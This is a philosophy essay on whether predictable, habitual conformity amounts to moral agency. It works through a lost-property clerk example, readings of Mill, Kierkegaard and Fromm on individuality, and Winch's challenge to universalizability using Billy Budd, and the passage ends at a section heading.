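# Whether predictable, unreflective conformity can be moral agency

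## Moral agency, conformity, habit and individuality defined

A being has moral agency when its conduct is its own in a way that matters morally. Philosophers generally attribute moral agency to ordinary adults but not to hurricanes or hammers. They disagree, however, about whether ordinary adults act as moral agents when they do the right thing out of habit, or because everyone around them does it, and never think it through for themselves.

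A clerk in a railway station's lost-property office hands over a wallet when someone describes it correctly. Every clerk there does the same, and he learned the procedure by watching them. He has followed it for years without asking whether it is a good procedure, or why wallets should go back to their owners at all. Anyone who has stood in the queue once can predict what he will do. Is he acting as a moral agent when he hands over a wallet, or merely doing what a well-run office gets its staff to do?

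Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, distinguishes the capacity for moral agency from its exercise on a particular occasion, so the question can be read in two ways. The narrow question is whether the clerk, who may well show moral agency outside the office, is also exercising that capacity when he hands over this wallet. The wide one is whether a being that always acted this way, at home as well as at work, would have the capacity at all.

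### Three claims about the clerk

Someone who calls the clerk a moral agent may mean that others can judge his conduct right or wrong, that he acts for moral reasons, or that he is accountable for what he does. People often make these claims together, but each can be true when another is false.

Openness to moral judgement requires the least of the clerk. *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Semler, 2025), uses the term "deontic moral agent" for a being whose actions can be morally right or wrong (deontic means to do with duty and permission). Such a being must be able to act intentionally and must grasp some moral concepts, such as wrongness. In Semler's examples, a patch of ice can injure a pedestrian without doing anything wrong, and a computer that "does the wrong thing" fails at its function without committing a wrong. The clerk is different, because he would do something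 morally wrong if he took a banknote from the wallet before handing it over. Few people would deny that he can act intentionally and grasps some moral concepts.

We can judge an act wrong without blaming the person who did it. In Semler's simplest case, a man is coerced into stealing a coworker's dog. He does wrong, but it would be reasonable not to hold him responsible. Semler then turns from single episodes to whole lives. A child who punches a classmate does wrong but is not fully responsible. The same is true of Lennie, the cognitively impaired man in *Of Mice and Men*, who kills unintentionally and only partly knows that he has done wrong.

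Semler argues that the child needs a separate category, and is not simply less responsible, because responsibility comes in degrees, whereas a being either is or is not the proper subject of a moral verdict. This may not convince everyone, since the grasp of moral concepts that makes a being a proper subject also seems to come in degrees, as Semler allows. But the case of the coerced thief is enough to separate the verdict on an act from the blame for it.

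The claim that the clerk acts for moral reasons is about what moves him. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally in favour of an action, such as the fact that the wallet belongs to the person at the counter, or that she cannot get home without it. In the opening piece of *Sorell vs Rowlands*, a debate published by the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), the philosopher Tom Sorell points out that an action may prevent harm even though the agent did not do it for that reason. He thinks morality calls for right results for the right reasons. A clerk who returned wallets only to shorten the queue would get the right result, but not for a moral reason. The example so far does not settle what moves our clerk. "That's how we do it" might be his whole reason, or it might stand in for a concern about owners that he has never put into words.

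Mark Rowlands, Sorell's opponent in that debate, says a person can act for a reason while having very little of it in mind. In IAI's interview *Animal Morality*, he describes a person who jumps into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, moved by concern and without reflecting, and he thinks some animals act in a similar way. In *Animal Morality*, Monsó, Benz-Schwarzburg and Bremhorst (2018) explain his view that animals probably lack the concepts and the awareness of their own thinking that responsibility requires, but may still be moved by sympathy or malice. Rowlands calls such creatures "moral subjects" to distinguish them from moral agents.

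Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, objects that these subjects respond to moral reasons but do not act for them, because acting for a reason requires the ability to keep track of it. One can raise the same worry about the clerk. He responds very reliably to whether a description fits, but he may not keep track of the fit as evidence that the wallet belongs to this person.

To be accountable is to be a fitting target of praise, blame and demands for justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains accountability using the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between accountability and attributability. An action is *attributable* to someone when it comes from his values and so shows something about what he cares for. When he is also held *accountable*, other people demand certain conduct of him and respond adversely if he fails to deliver it. Because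 adverse treatment raises questions of fairness, Watson allows that accountability may have conditions of its own, for instance that the person's upbringing did not make it overwhelmingly difficult to learn respect for the standard he is held to. Philosophers known as attributionists hold instead that someone is accountable for any action attributable to him.

It also matters whether a person escapes blame through what Watson calls an "excuse" or through an "exemption", a contrast that goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Suppose a thief watches a traveller drop her wallet, sees what is in it, and describes it perfectly to the clerk, who hands it over. The clerk has an excuse. When the traveller learns what happened, she should be less angry with him, but she may still demand care from him. A four-year-old who had wandered behind the counter and given the wallet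 away would be exempt, because nobody could reasonably have demanded better of him. Doubts about the unthinking clerk's accountability are doubts about whether he is exempt, which is the more drastic possibility. If the traveller asks why he let her wallet go and he can only answer that this is what clerks do, it is unclear whether she can treat him as a participant in the conversation.

### A weaker and a stronger sense of moral agency

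Moral agency can mean acting for moral reasons, the weaker sense, or being accountable, the stronger sense. Semler's deontic agency is less demanding than both because it does not require reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when they change.

The weaker sense can apply without the stronger. Rowlands thinks this is true of some animals. He holds that moral considerations motivate them, but he finds the medieval practice of putting animals on trial silly. Conversely, an accountable adult may sometimes act for no moral reason, as most thieves do when they steal.

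People who disagree about moral agency often answer different questions without noticing. *Moral Agent*, from the University of Texas teaching site Ethics Unwrapped, combines two senses of the term by defining a moral agent as a person who can tell right from wrong and whom others can hold accountable. Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* treats accountability as part of the concept of moral agency, which requires both free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. Sorell and Rowlands are arguing about the weaker sense, which leaves out accountability. In *Sorell vs Rowlands*, Sorell says that behaviour is moral only if certain kinds of reason produce it. *The Mental Homologies of Mammals* uses the term much more loosely, counting mammals as moral agents because they learn the rights and wrongs of their social group, a standard the clerk would meet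 by learning the rules of the office.

Specialists also define moral agency loosely. Semler compares three of them. Haksar describes moral agents as those whom others expect to meet the demands of morality, then adds accountability, duties, and openness to praise and blame, but does not say whether an agent needs all of these. Watson starts from competence in moral matters and adds self-government and answerability to others, but does not make clear whether these are part of moral agency or only means to competence. Arpaly offers a theory of moral worth, which is the credit an agent earns for a particular act, and does not define moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, reviewed the debate about whether machines can be moral agents and found the key concepts so confused that opponents might not be addressing the same question.

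The clerk can cause the same confusion. One observer calls him a moral agent because he would hate to see a traveller stranded. Another says he is not one because he could not defend the procedure if challenged. Both may be right about him, because they mean different things by "moral agent" and so do not yet disagree.

### What the example runs together

The clerk does what his colleagues do, and he does it predictably, out of habit and without reflection. He also shows no individuality, which matters because one argument against his moral agency is that a moral agent must choose for himself. These properties are separate, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

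*Conformity* is acting as others do because they do, or as a shared standard prescribes because the standard prescribes it. Two clerks in different cities who independently arrive at the same procedure are not conforming to each other, since neither's behavior depends on the other's.

A *habit* is an acquired disposition to act in a certain way in familiar circumstances without deliberating. Habits need not involve other people, so even someone living alone on an island could have them.

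*Reflection* is stepping back from an inclination or a rule and asking whether to act on it. In IAI's *Can Animals Be Moral*, Rowlands describes a more demanding Kantian tradition, in which a moral agent must be able to scrutinise her motives in light of her moral principles. In the plain sense, a clerk who pauses over a doubtful claim and asks himself "should I really give her this?" has reflected, whether or not he has any principles in mind.

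*Predictability* is the degree to which someone who knows the agent and the circumstances can tell in advance what the agent will do. It depends partly on the observer, since a spouse can predict actions that a stranger cannot. Predictable actions can also come about in different ways. An observer might predict that a clerk will return a wallet from knowing that he always does, and that an honest friend will return one from knowing how much she would mind keeping it.

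"Individuality" has at least three senses. *Distinctness* is behaving differently from others. *Authorship* is acting on a judgement one has made oneself, whether or not others judge alike. *Non-substitutability* is facing a decision that nobody else could make in one's place. The clerk lacks all three, because every clerk in the office does the same, he has never judged the matter himself, and a colleague could deal with the next claim just as well. He might be non-substitutable if the colleague had stolen from him and he had to decide whether to forgive her, since it is hard to see how anyone else could forgive her on his behalf.

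Authorship is close to reflection but not the same. A clerk might reflect on a procedure, fail to make up his mind, and go along with the office anyway, in which case he does not act on his own judgement. Another clerk might have settled the question ten years ago and acted on his answer ever since without thinking about it again. He is the author of his conduct although he no longer reflects on it.

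Four variants of the clerk show how the properties come apart.

In her first week, Ruth worries that a thief could memorise what is in a wallet. She considers asking for identity papers, but notices that people often lose their papers along with their wallet, and she finds nothing better than the office's procedure. She also decides that claimants deserve the same treatment at every counter. She therefore does as the others do because they do it, and she thinks it over again at each claim.

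Colin counts the banknotes aloud before he hands a wallet back. Nobody taught him to do this, nobody else does it, and he does not know when or why he started.

Maud acts on a whim. One day she goes by the description, the next she gives the wallet to whoever looks most worried, and once she asked a claimant to sing. None of her colleagues work like this, and she has never considered whether she should.

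Peter weighs every claim afresh and always reaches the same result, which matches the office's procedure. He would do the same even if all his colleagues did something else. People who know what he cares about could predict his decision.

| | Conforms | Acts from habit | Reflects | Predictable | Distinct | Author of the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clerk | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
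| Ruth, following the procedure | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Colin, counting the notes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Maud, choosing a claimant | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Peter, judging a claim | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

The table has no column for non-substitutability because all five people would have the same entry, as any of them could take over another's shift. Ruth and Peter still act on their own judgements, so authorship does not depend on being irreplaceable. It does not depend on standing out either, and Colin and Maud stand out without having judged anything.

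In real offices, conformity, habit and lack of reflection usually occur together, so it is easy to mistake an objection to one for an objection to another. Objecting that the original clerk only does what everyone does would also count against Ruth, and objecting that anyone could have predicted his decision would also count against Peter.

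## The argument that moral agency requires choosing for oneself

People who deny that the lost-property clerk is a moral agent usually object to more than his resemblance to his colleagues. They think the office has done his judging for him. Call their reasoning the argument from individuality. It goes roughly like this:

1. A person exercises moral agency in an act only if the act issues from her own judgement.
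2. When a person's conduct merely matches a shared standard, it issues from the standard and not from her own judgement.
3. So a person whose conduct merely matches a shared standard is not exercising moral agency.

This conclusion answers the narrow question, about the clerk at his counter. Anyone who wants to answer the wide question, about a being that never acts in any other way, needs a further premise:

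4. A being that never exercises moral agency loses the capacity for it, or never acquires it.

The name covers several related arguments, and this version is a reconstruction that no single author put forward. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), comes close to premise 2 when he writes that someone who acts from custom "makes no choice", and his view that mental powers grow only through use leads towards premise 4. Erich Fromm (1942), in *The Fear of Freedom*, the British edition of *Escape from Freedom*, extends premise 2 to people who sincerely believe they have decided for themselves. Søren Kierkegaard, in *The Crowd is Untruth*, connects responsibility with acting as a single individual, which is close to premise 1. But none of them makes the general claim that moral agency requires a judgement of one's own.

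That premise still has some intuitive support, as one of Fromm's cases illustrates. A hypnotist tells a man that when he wakes he will look for a manuscript he believes he has brought with him, fail to find it, and angrily suspect a third person of stealing it. The hypnotist also tells him to forget these instructions. The man wakes and does all of this. He even invents evidence, for example that the supposed thief badly needed the manuscript. Few of us would blame him for the accusation, partly because he has a false belief, which might excuse anyone. But if the hypnotist had planted only the anger, and the man had thrown a glass at someone he knew to be innocent, we would still hesitate to blame him. A natural explanation is that the anger was not really his. This leaves open whether a clerk who has learned his job from his colleagues is at all like a man acting on a hypnotist's suggestion.

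### Custom, the crowd and the automaton

Mill's chapter on individuality defends people's freedom to live in their own way, at their own risk, so long as they do not harm others. He thinks young people should learn what earlier generations found out, and that customs are evidence of what experience has taught other people. But an adult has several reasons not to follow a custom automatically. The people who established it may have had too little experience, or misread what they had. The custom may suit them but not him. And even if the custom is good and suits him, following it merely because it is the custom develops none of his distinctively human qualities.

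The argument from individuality needs that point about development because the point holds however good the custom is. The lost-property procedure may be the best anyone could devise, but Mill would still say that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice. He compares these faculties to muscles. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation, whereas someone who chooses for himself must observe, foresee, decide and hold to his decision. Mill adds that even if there were nothing new to do, people would have no reason to forget why they do the old things and to do them like cattle. This description may fit the clerk, who has never asked why wallets should go back to their owners.

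Mill applies the same thought to desires. A person whose desires and impulses are not his own has no character, any more than a steam engine does. He thought this was common in the England of his day, where people asked what was usual for someone of their position. In his view, it no longer occurred to them to prefer anything that was not customary, so they were not suppressing their own preferences to fit in.

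Much of this comes from Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian reformer who wrote a book in 1791–2 about the proper limits of state power. According to the *Editor's Introduction* to two extracts from that book, an English translation appeared in 1854, in time to influence Mill. Humboldt held that the true end of a human being is the highest and most harmonious development of his powers, and that this requires both freedom and a variety of situations. He thought that even the freest and most self-reliant person suffers when everyone's position is the same. Ancient states educated their young in common and made them alike, which he saw as an attack on the inner life. Yet he admired the ancients for their depth of thought and strength of will, and said that their energy compensated for their uniformity. So although Humboldt valued variety, he did not assume that people who resemble one another must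 have feeble minds.

Kierkegaard is more concerned with responsibility. He says that a crowd, whether rich or poor, either makes the individual wholly unrepentant and irresponsible or reduces his responsibility to a fraction. In his example, no single soldier dared to lay a hand on the Roman general Caius Marius, but three or four women who thought of themselves as a crowd found the courage, because they could hope that nobody could say who did it or started it. In *The Sickness unto Death*, he describes someone absorbed in worldly business who finds it easier and safer to be like the others, "a copy, a number", and whose loss of self attracts less notice than the loss of five dollars would.

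Members of the crowd in the passage about Marius are still accountable for what they do, because their hope of escaping identification makes sense only if there is someone to identify. The women attacked Marius with their own hands, and being in a crowd helped them hide it, perhaps from themselves as well. This may be why Kierkegaard calls the crowd "untruth".

Fromm, who drew on psychoanalysis, wanted to explain why millions of people willingly gave up their freedom to fascism. The chapter *Mechanisms of Escape* describes "automaton conformity", which he considers how normal people in modern society usually deal with feeling alone and powerless. They adopt the personality their culture offers, much as some animals take on the colours of their surroundings, and stop feeling anxious but lose their own selves.

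Mill's conformists might well admit that they were following custom. Fromm thinks that most conformists would deny it. He imagines someone on an island asking a fisherman and two summer visitors about the weather. All three have heard the forecast on the radio. The fisherman weighs the wind, temperature and humidity, and perhaps mentions the forecast to support his opinion or to disagree with it. One visitor says that he cannot judge and only knows what the radio said. The other thinks for a minute, then gives an opinion identical to the forecast and some reasons involving the wind. He has forgotten that he got the opinion from the radio. Fromm believes that people acquire many of their political opinions in this way, as well as their admiration for Rembrandt, and that many of our decisions are likewise "not really our own". He supports this mainly with illustrations, so a reader can accept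 that such things happen without accepting that they are usual.

### Individuality as behaving differently

The argument fails if one's "own judgement" has to differ from other people's. Suppose three people see a van go through a red light and hit a cyclist, and all three tell the police so. None of them is less of a moral agent because the others said the same, and a witness who changed the colour of the light to be original would be lying. If all three used the same odd phrases, the police might suspect that someone had coached them. Similarity can therefore be a sign that people are not speaking for themselves, but it is not itself a fault in their testimony.

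Immanuel Kant thought that moral agents must govern themselves by their own reason, and he expected them to agree about what morality requires because he held that the moral law binds every rational being. Two people who ask themselves whether they may make a promise they do not intend to keep should therefore both conclude that they may not, and their agreement makes neither of them less self-governing. Peter Winch and Raimond Gaita have doubted whether one person's moral decision can always substitute for another's, but this doubt does not imply that anyone must behave unusually.

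Distinctness also depends on what other people do. A clerk might think the procedure over at the weekend and start asking claimants for identity papers on Monday. If all her colleagues have copied her by Friday, she is no longer distinct, but she is doing the same thing for the same reasons. It would be odd if her colleagues could take away her moral agency by following her example. Standing out also doesn't show that someone is independent. A clerk who always did the opposite of his colleagues would have to watch them closely, and they could get him to do almost anything by doing the reverse.

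In *On Liberty*, Mill praises eccentricity and calls the mere refusal to follow custom a service, but he is writing about his own age. He thought public opinion had made eccentricity a reproach and that eccentric people could help to break its hold. He does not recommend difference for its own sake, since he says that in other times there was no advantage in acting differently from the mass unless one also acted better. Fromm does not require difference at all. He says a thought can be original even if others have had it before, provided that the person who has it used her own thinking to discover something.

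It is more plausible to treat uniformity as a sign that people have not chosen for themselves. Mill thinks people differ in character at least as much as in the shape of their feet, so if everyone in a town lives the same way, many of them have probably never considered what would suit them. This inference is reasonable for careers and amusements but poor for lost wallets, because nearly everyone who loses a wallet wants it back, and clerks who thought hard about it would probably still agree that the owner should get it.

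Mill recommends individuality in things that do not primarily concern others. A lost wallet concerns the person who lost it, so he would not have asked for variety in how people handle one. He also says that holding people to rigid rules of justice for the sake of others develops the feelings and capacities directed at the good of others. He would probably have objected less to the clerk's conduct at the counter than to his choice of career, if the clerk had taken the job only because young men of his station usually did.

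### Individuality as judging for oneself

The argument is stronger if one's "own judgement" means a judgement one has made oneself. The honest witnesses are then no longer counterexamples, since each reports what she saw. Ruth and Peter are not counterexamples either, since both have thought about how to deal with a lost wallet. The contrarian clerk rightly fails the test, because he has made no judgement about wallets at all. But the argument must now explain what makes a judgement someone's own, and the obvious explanations do not work.

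Fromm often writes as though a judgement is one's own if it originated in oneself, and alien if it came from outside. Taken literally, this would make nearly every judgement alien. The fisherman presumably learned to read the wind from older fishermen, and Ruth learned from somebody that stealing is wrong. Fromm also holds that culture produces people's passions and anxieties, so he cannot mean that everything from outside is alien.

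A feeling of ownership is not enough either, because the hypnotised man feels that his anger is his own. Being able to give reasons is also not enough. The second visitor can give reasons for his opinion about the weather, and even good reasons may have nothing to do with why someone acts. Fromm describes a man who refuses to lend money to a relative in difficulties, saying that a loan would only encourage the relative to be irresponsible. He may be right, and he believes that this is his motive, but he would have refused anyway because he is stingy.

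The fisherman differs from the second visitor in what would change his mind. If the wind had turned, the fisherman might well have given a different answer, whereas the visitor would still have agreed with the radio and found something else to say about the wind. One could therefore call a judgement someone's own when it depends on her grasp of the reasons for it. This seems the best way to make sense of Fromm's examples, but it makes authorship close to reasons-responsiveness, and people can respond to reasons without stepping back to reflect. A clerk who has never questioned the procedure may still hesitate when a woman describes a wallet perfectly and the child beside her says, "But Mum, that isn't yours." Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard require more, since each, in a different way, ties the ownership of an action to reflection.

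Conduct that matches a shared standard often comes from both the standard and the person's own judgement, which is also a problem for the premise that it comes from the standard alone. Someone who adds up a column of figures follows rules she did not invent and gets the answer anyone else would get, but she has still done the sum herself. Fromm's more modest visitor, who admits that he cannot judge the weather, might take an umbrella because the radio forecast rain, but he may have judged for himself that the forecasters know more about it than he does. Mill leaves room for such people. He contrasts blind and mechanical adherence to custom with following it intelligently, and he thinks it is to the average man's credit that he can follow others towards wise and noble things "with his eyes open".

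The argument depends heavily on the word "merely". Someone who merely conforms in the sense the premise needs would follow the standard whatever it prescribed and whatever was happening in front of him. The lost-property clerk is not like this. The office's procedure probably does not specify how closely a description must fit, so when a claimant calls a tan wallet "brownish", the clerk has to decide whether that is near enough. He makes small decisions like this all day. A defender of the argument could reply that these decisions are about how to apply the procedure, and that moral agency requires judging whether the procedure is any good. But that requirement is more demanding than premise 1 and needs its own argument.

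### A condition of agency or an ideal of life

Even if conformists lack authorship, they might still be moral agents who live less well than they could, and Mill's wording mostly suggests that he saw them this way. In his chapter title, Mill calls individuality one of the elements of well-being. When he imagines someone who stays on a good path without using his own judgement, he asks what will be that person's "comparative worth as a human being", which assumes that the person is already a human being. Mill also says in the first sentence of *On Liberty* that his subject is civil or social liberty, not the liberty of the will. A person can likewise fall short of Humboldt's "true end of Man" without ceasing to be an agent.

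The conformist in *The Sickness unto Death* does not dare to believe in himself and finds it too hazardous to be himself. Kierkegaard seems to be describing a failure of nerve, which we find in agents but not in tools.

Fromm is harder to read as describing only an ideal, because he says that the conformist loses his self. In a passage that the Philosophical Society reproduces, he says that modern man cannot use his freedom to follow his own will because he has lost track of his wishes, thoughts and feelings. If knowing them were a condition of moral agency, most normal people, by Fromm's estimate, would fail to be moral agents in much of what they do. Fromm does not draw that conclusion, and it would fit badly with his hope that ordinary people will take an active part in running their workplaces and their society.

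If Mill had thought that conformists were not moral agents, he would probably have treated them differently from other adults when they do harm. He says that people may respond to unjustified harm with disapproval and, when necessary, with active interference, and he makes no exception for someone who only did what everyone around him did. (Hannah Arendt similarly thought that Adolf Eichmann was unthinking but still guilty.) Near the beginning of the book, Mill lists exceptions to the principle of liberty, including people who still need others to take care of them and, in a passage that reflects the colonial attitudes of his time, whole societies that he considers immature. He does not mention conformists, although he believed that every class in England included them.

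This evidence is not conclusive. Mill's exceptions are about who may be coerced for their own good, not about who deserves blame. People can also use disapproval to control someone without thinking him accountable, as they do when they scold a dog. But nothing in the chapter suggests that Mill saw his neighbours that way.

Those who read Mill more strongly can reply that he counts "moral preference" among the faculties that only choice can exercise, and that he says people who never follow their own nature end up with no nature to follow. Fromm gives an example of how a moral capacity might disappear. A five-year-old girl sees that her mother talks constantly of love but is cold and selfish. The girl depends on her mother, who will not tolerate criticism, so she suppresses what she has seen and soon no longer notices it. Someone who completely lost the ability to judge such things would surely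 not be a moral agent. So individuality might be an ideal when fully developed and yet, in some minimum amount, a condition of agency, just as physical fitness is an ideal but a person needs some of it to stand up.

This is a good reply, and it fits Mill's remark that the question can only be one of degree. But it does not show that ordinary conformists fall below the minimum. Mill says that they still exercise choice, though only among things commonly done. He also imagines automatons in human form that could build houses, try legal cases and say prayers. He thinks replacing even the "starved specimens" around him with these machines would be a considerable loss, so he evidently saw a difference between them. His comparison with muscles suggests the same, since unexercised muscles are weak but can usually still do some work.

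How much moral judgement people must exercise to keep the capacity for it is partly an empirical question, and Mill answers it only with observations about his own society and some sweeping remarks about others. Whether the clerk keeps the capacity would depend a good deal on his life outside the office. If he spends his evenings working out whether to trust his brother with their mother's savings, he is getting plenty of practice. A man who copied his neighbours in every decision would be a better example for the argument from individuality, but he would struggle to decide whom to copy as soon as two of them disagreed.

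## Whether a moral decision can belong to only one person

A man who copies his neighbours assumes that what is right for them is also right for him. Most moral philosophers would agree, provided that he resembles them in the ways that matter. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick made this a principle about judgement. In the version that Peter Winch discusses in "The Universalizability of Moral Judgements" (1965), if I judge an action right for myself, I "implicitly judge it to be right" for anyone whose "nature and circumstances" do not differ from mine in certain important respects. Universalizability can be written as a conditional:

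> If X is the right thing for A to do, and neither B nor B's situation differs from A or A's situation in any relevant respect, then X is the right thing for B to do.

We assume all the time that what one person should do, anyone else in the same position should do too. Levy's doctoral thesis, *On Moral Understanding*, which defends a version of Winch's view, gives the example of a five o'clock bus. If you need to catch it and are ten minutes' walk from the stop, you should leave at ten to five, and so should anyone else in your position, unless they walk faster.

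Winch, a British philosopher in the tradition of Ludwig Wittgenstein, thought the principle fails for certain decisions. If he is right, someone facing such a decision cannot settle it by learning what was right for another person in the same situation. Her decision would then be non-substitutable in a strong sense.

The German sociologist and philosopher Georg Simmel had gone further in a 1913 essay on what he called the "individual law". Simmel thought, against Kant, that a moral demand could arise from the whole course of a person's life and hold for that person alone. The demand would still be objective, because it would hold whatever the person wished, and the person could fail to recognise it. Simmel meant this as an account of moral obligation in general, whereas Winch's argument covers a much smaller class of cases.

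### Captain Vere's decision

Winch's main example comes from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. The navy has taken Billy, a sailor of angelic character, from a merchant ship to serve on HMS *Indomitable*. Claggart, the master-at-arms, persecutes him and finally accuses him before Captain Vere of inciting mutiny. The accusation is false, but Billy has a speech impediment and in his distress he cannot answer. He hits Claggart, who falls, strikes his head and dies. Military law requires the death penalty. Vere believes that Billy is "innocent before God", but decides that he must hang.

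Winch argues that this is a conflict within morality. Vere has sworn an oath as an officer and believes that life in the service depends on people keeping such oaths, so military law has a moral claim on him. He sees just as clearly that it would be unjust to kill Billy. Either claim would give him a clear answer if he could ignore the other.

Winch then imagines himself in Vere's place, with the same facts and concerns, and finds that he could not have condemned Billy. Yet he does not think Vere acted wrongly.

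Winch's explanation is that, in a situation like Vere's, deciding what to do is part of finding out what is right. Sidgwick, as Winch understands him, treats the two as separate. Vere knows the facts and the law, but he does not know what he ought to do until he has made up his mind. He then learns something about himself, namely what he must do or what is possible for him. Winch calls these "moral modalities", because "must" and "possible" here mark moral limits and not physical ones. Vere finds that he must uphold the law and Winch finds that he cannot condemn an innocent man, but neither has found out what anyone else must do.

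Winch concludes that two people whose situations do not differ in any relevant way can both be correct when one says "X is the right thing for me to do" and the other says that X is the wrong thing for her. In the same passage, which Thomas (1997) quotes in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, Winch adds that merely believing an action right does not make it right. Vere agonises because he might get the answer wrong. Levy says his agonising would look histrionic if he believed that whatever he did would be right.

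Winch's wider view of reasons helps to explain why he thought two serious people could differ here. According to Hertzberg's *Philosophy as the Art of Disagreement*, Winch held that what a person comes to see as a reason partly expresses who that person is. Winch wrote that "the agent is his perspective", though he denied that anyone could create a perspective by choosing it. In one of his last essays he backed away from the word "perspective" because he thought it played down the conflicts that can arise between moral outlooks.

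Winch's use of himself in the example is a little awkward. If deciding is part of finding out, a philosopher who has never commanded a warship has not found out what he would have to do in command of one. Levy replies to this problem that decisions in actual situations are distinct and fundamental. This may save Winch's account of deciding, but "I could not have done it" remains a prediction.

Levy also gives a case closer to ordinary life, in which a man discovers that his father is embezzling money. He knows the embezzlement is wrong and may even wish for his father to be caught, but he decides that he, as the son, cannot be the one to report him. Later he reads about another son who, as far as he can tell, was in the same position and turned his father in. He thinks he did the right thing, but he need not think the other son did wrong. He can hold both views without doubting that the cases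 are alike, and without having lacked the nerve to report his own father.

### Character as one of the circumstances

Sidgwick's principle refers to the agent's nature as well as his circumstances, so its defenders can reply that Vere and Winch have different characters. If so, the principle does not apply to them, and Winch has not contradicted it.

But if every difference in character counts, the principle is nearly useless. Vere could infer what would be right for his exact double, but not for the officer next to him. Nor could anyone use the principle to accuse another person of inconsistency, because the accused could always reply that their characters differ. If character does not count, then Vere and Winch are relevantly alike, yet the same act is right for one and wrong for the other. The case then contradicts the principle, assuming Winch has described it correctly.

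Bessemans (2012), in *Universalizability in Moral Judgments*, looks for a middle position between these results and credits the idea to the philosopher Aurel Kolnai. On this view, differences between agents count when they are relevant to the situation. A bystander can therefore judge that someone acted rightly even if the bystander would have acted differently, and moral judgements remain universalizable.

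This works well for abilities. A poor swimmer should not jump into a rough sea after a drowning man, and neither should any other poor swimmer. The relevant feature in Winch's case is harder to identify. Perhaps the principle is that anyone who finds, after serious thought, that he cannot condemn an innocent man ought not to condemn one. This principle has some content, since it does not justify a captain who acquits Billy to save himself trouble. But Winch would not have given it as his reason. Vaughan (2025), in *Moral Particulars in Literature*, stresses that Winch appeals to no consideration beyond those that Vere appeals to. If asked why he would acquit Billy, Winch would presumably talk about Billy's innocence and not about his own inability to condemn him. So the principle might be true of Winch without having helped him find out what to do.

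Leo Zaibert comes to a similar conclusion in *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking* (2021). He thinks the principle of treating like cases alike survives the challenge in a sense, but that this is neither "an unqualified victory nor an inspiring result".

A defender of universalizability could also say that morality permitted either choice. Thomas describes a proposal of this kind by the philosopher David Wiggins. Judgements about the values at stake are true or false, on this proposal, but the values are of different kinds, have no common measure, and do not fully determine what to do. Perhaps any captain in Vere's position was permitted to hang Billy and also permitted to acquit him. This seems a natural description of the two sons. It fits Winch less well, because he said that he could not have hanged Billy. But people sometimes feel bound to do what morality leaves optional. A woman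 may feel that she must nurse her dying father at home, and yet see nothing wrong with her neighbour choosing a hospice. We cannot tell from Winch's example whether his "could not" is like hers.

### Whether Vere was right

Many readers will think Vere was simply wrong to hang an innocent man. Wiggins found Winch's argument deeply interesting but complained that Winch had ignored Melville's thought that war can make men like Vere dangerously mad. If war did this to Vere, the two men do not both judge correctly, and the example fails.

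Konstantin Kolenda objected in 1975 that Vere's decision has moral content only if Vere regarded it as correct for any other captain too. Vaughan's reading of the story supports this, since on it Vere believes that anyone in his position owes allegiance to the King and must apply the code. It would be strange for a judge to say, "The law requires me to hang you, but it might not require it of my colleague." Winch could reply that Vere was right about himself and mistaken about other captains. But this reply is uncomfortable because Vere seems to rely on the duties of his office, which are the same for whoever holds it. Levy's son is a better example here because he does not claim to be doing what sons in general must do.

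Lilian Alweiss disputes the description of the dilemma. According to Lynette Reid's *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere* (2019), Alweiss thinks Vere faces a clash between a moral duty and a political one. Winch would answer that Vere's oath binds him morally. This is plausible, since most of us think it wrong to break a solemn promise, even one made to a government.

In *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003), Alweiss also argues that Winch's examples show only that we face dilemmas when moral theory fails to provide an answer, not that moral issues have a force independent of theory. She is right at least that Vere would have no dilemma unless he held the general principles that officers should keep their oaths and that nobody should kill the innocent. But it doesn't follow that a better theory would give him and Winch the same answer.

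Winch's claim can be read in two ways. He might be declining to call Vere wrong, or he might be saying that Vere was right. Levy relies on the first, more cautious reading, in which withholding judgement respects the other person's individuality. This reading is compatible with universalizability, which concerns what is right, not how ready we should be to judge each other. Only the bolder claim, that both men are correct, contradicts the principle. Bessemans thinks the ambiguity in Winch's text reveals an inconsistency in his judgement.

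Cowley, in *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability*, agrees that Winch uses "moral rightness" ambiguously but believes this can be fixed. He does not think anyone has refuted the argument. He holds that condemning Billy legitimately struck Vere as correct but did not strike Winch that way, and that there is nothing further to settle between them. Many moral realists, who think facts make moral judgements true or false, would insist that one of them had misperceived the situation. Cowley accepts that Winch needs a robust defence against the charge of relativism.

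The philosopher Craig Taylor has tried to explain how "I could not do it" can bear on what is right. He thinks most critics took Winch to be expressing scepticism about moral theory and so missed his central idea, that what is right for someone may depend on what is morally possible for them. A moral incapacity differs from a phobia because moral values explain it, and it also differs from an ordinary firm commitment. Taylor imagines someone who turns down a job reporting on luxury resorts, saying that she cannot give up the healthy way of life she has chosen. A friend could reasonably suggest that she thinks too much of her health, but it would be a tasteless joke to suggest that Winch thinks too much of innocence.

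This makes it easier to see Winch's "could not" as a moral statement and not a report of squeamishness. But a moral incapacity may not settle what is right. A man might find it impossible to testify against his brother, who has killed a child. His loyalty is a moral value and it explains why he cannot speak, but he may still be wrong to keep silent. Taylor's defence is more convincing in Vere's case because the weighty moral considerations on both sides give some reason to think that a person of good judgement could decide either way.

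### Gaita on problems for particular people

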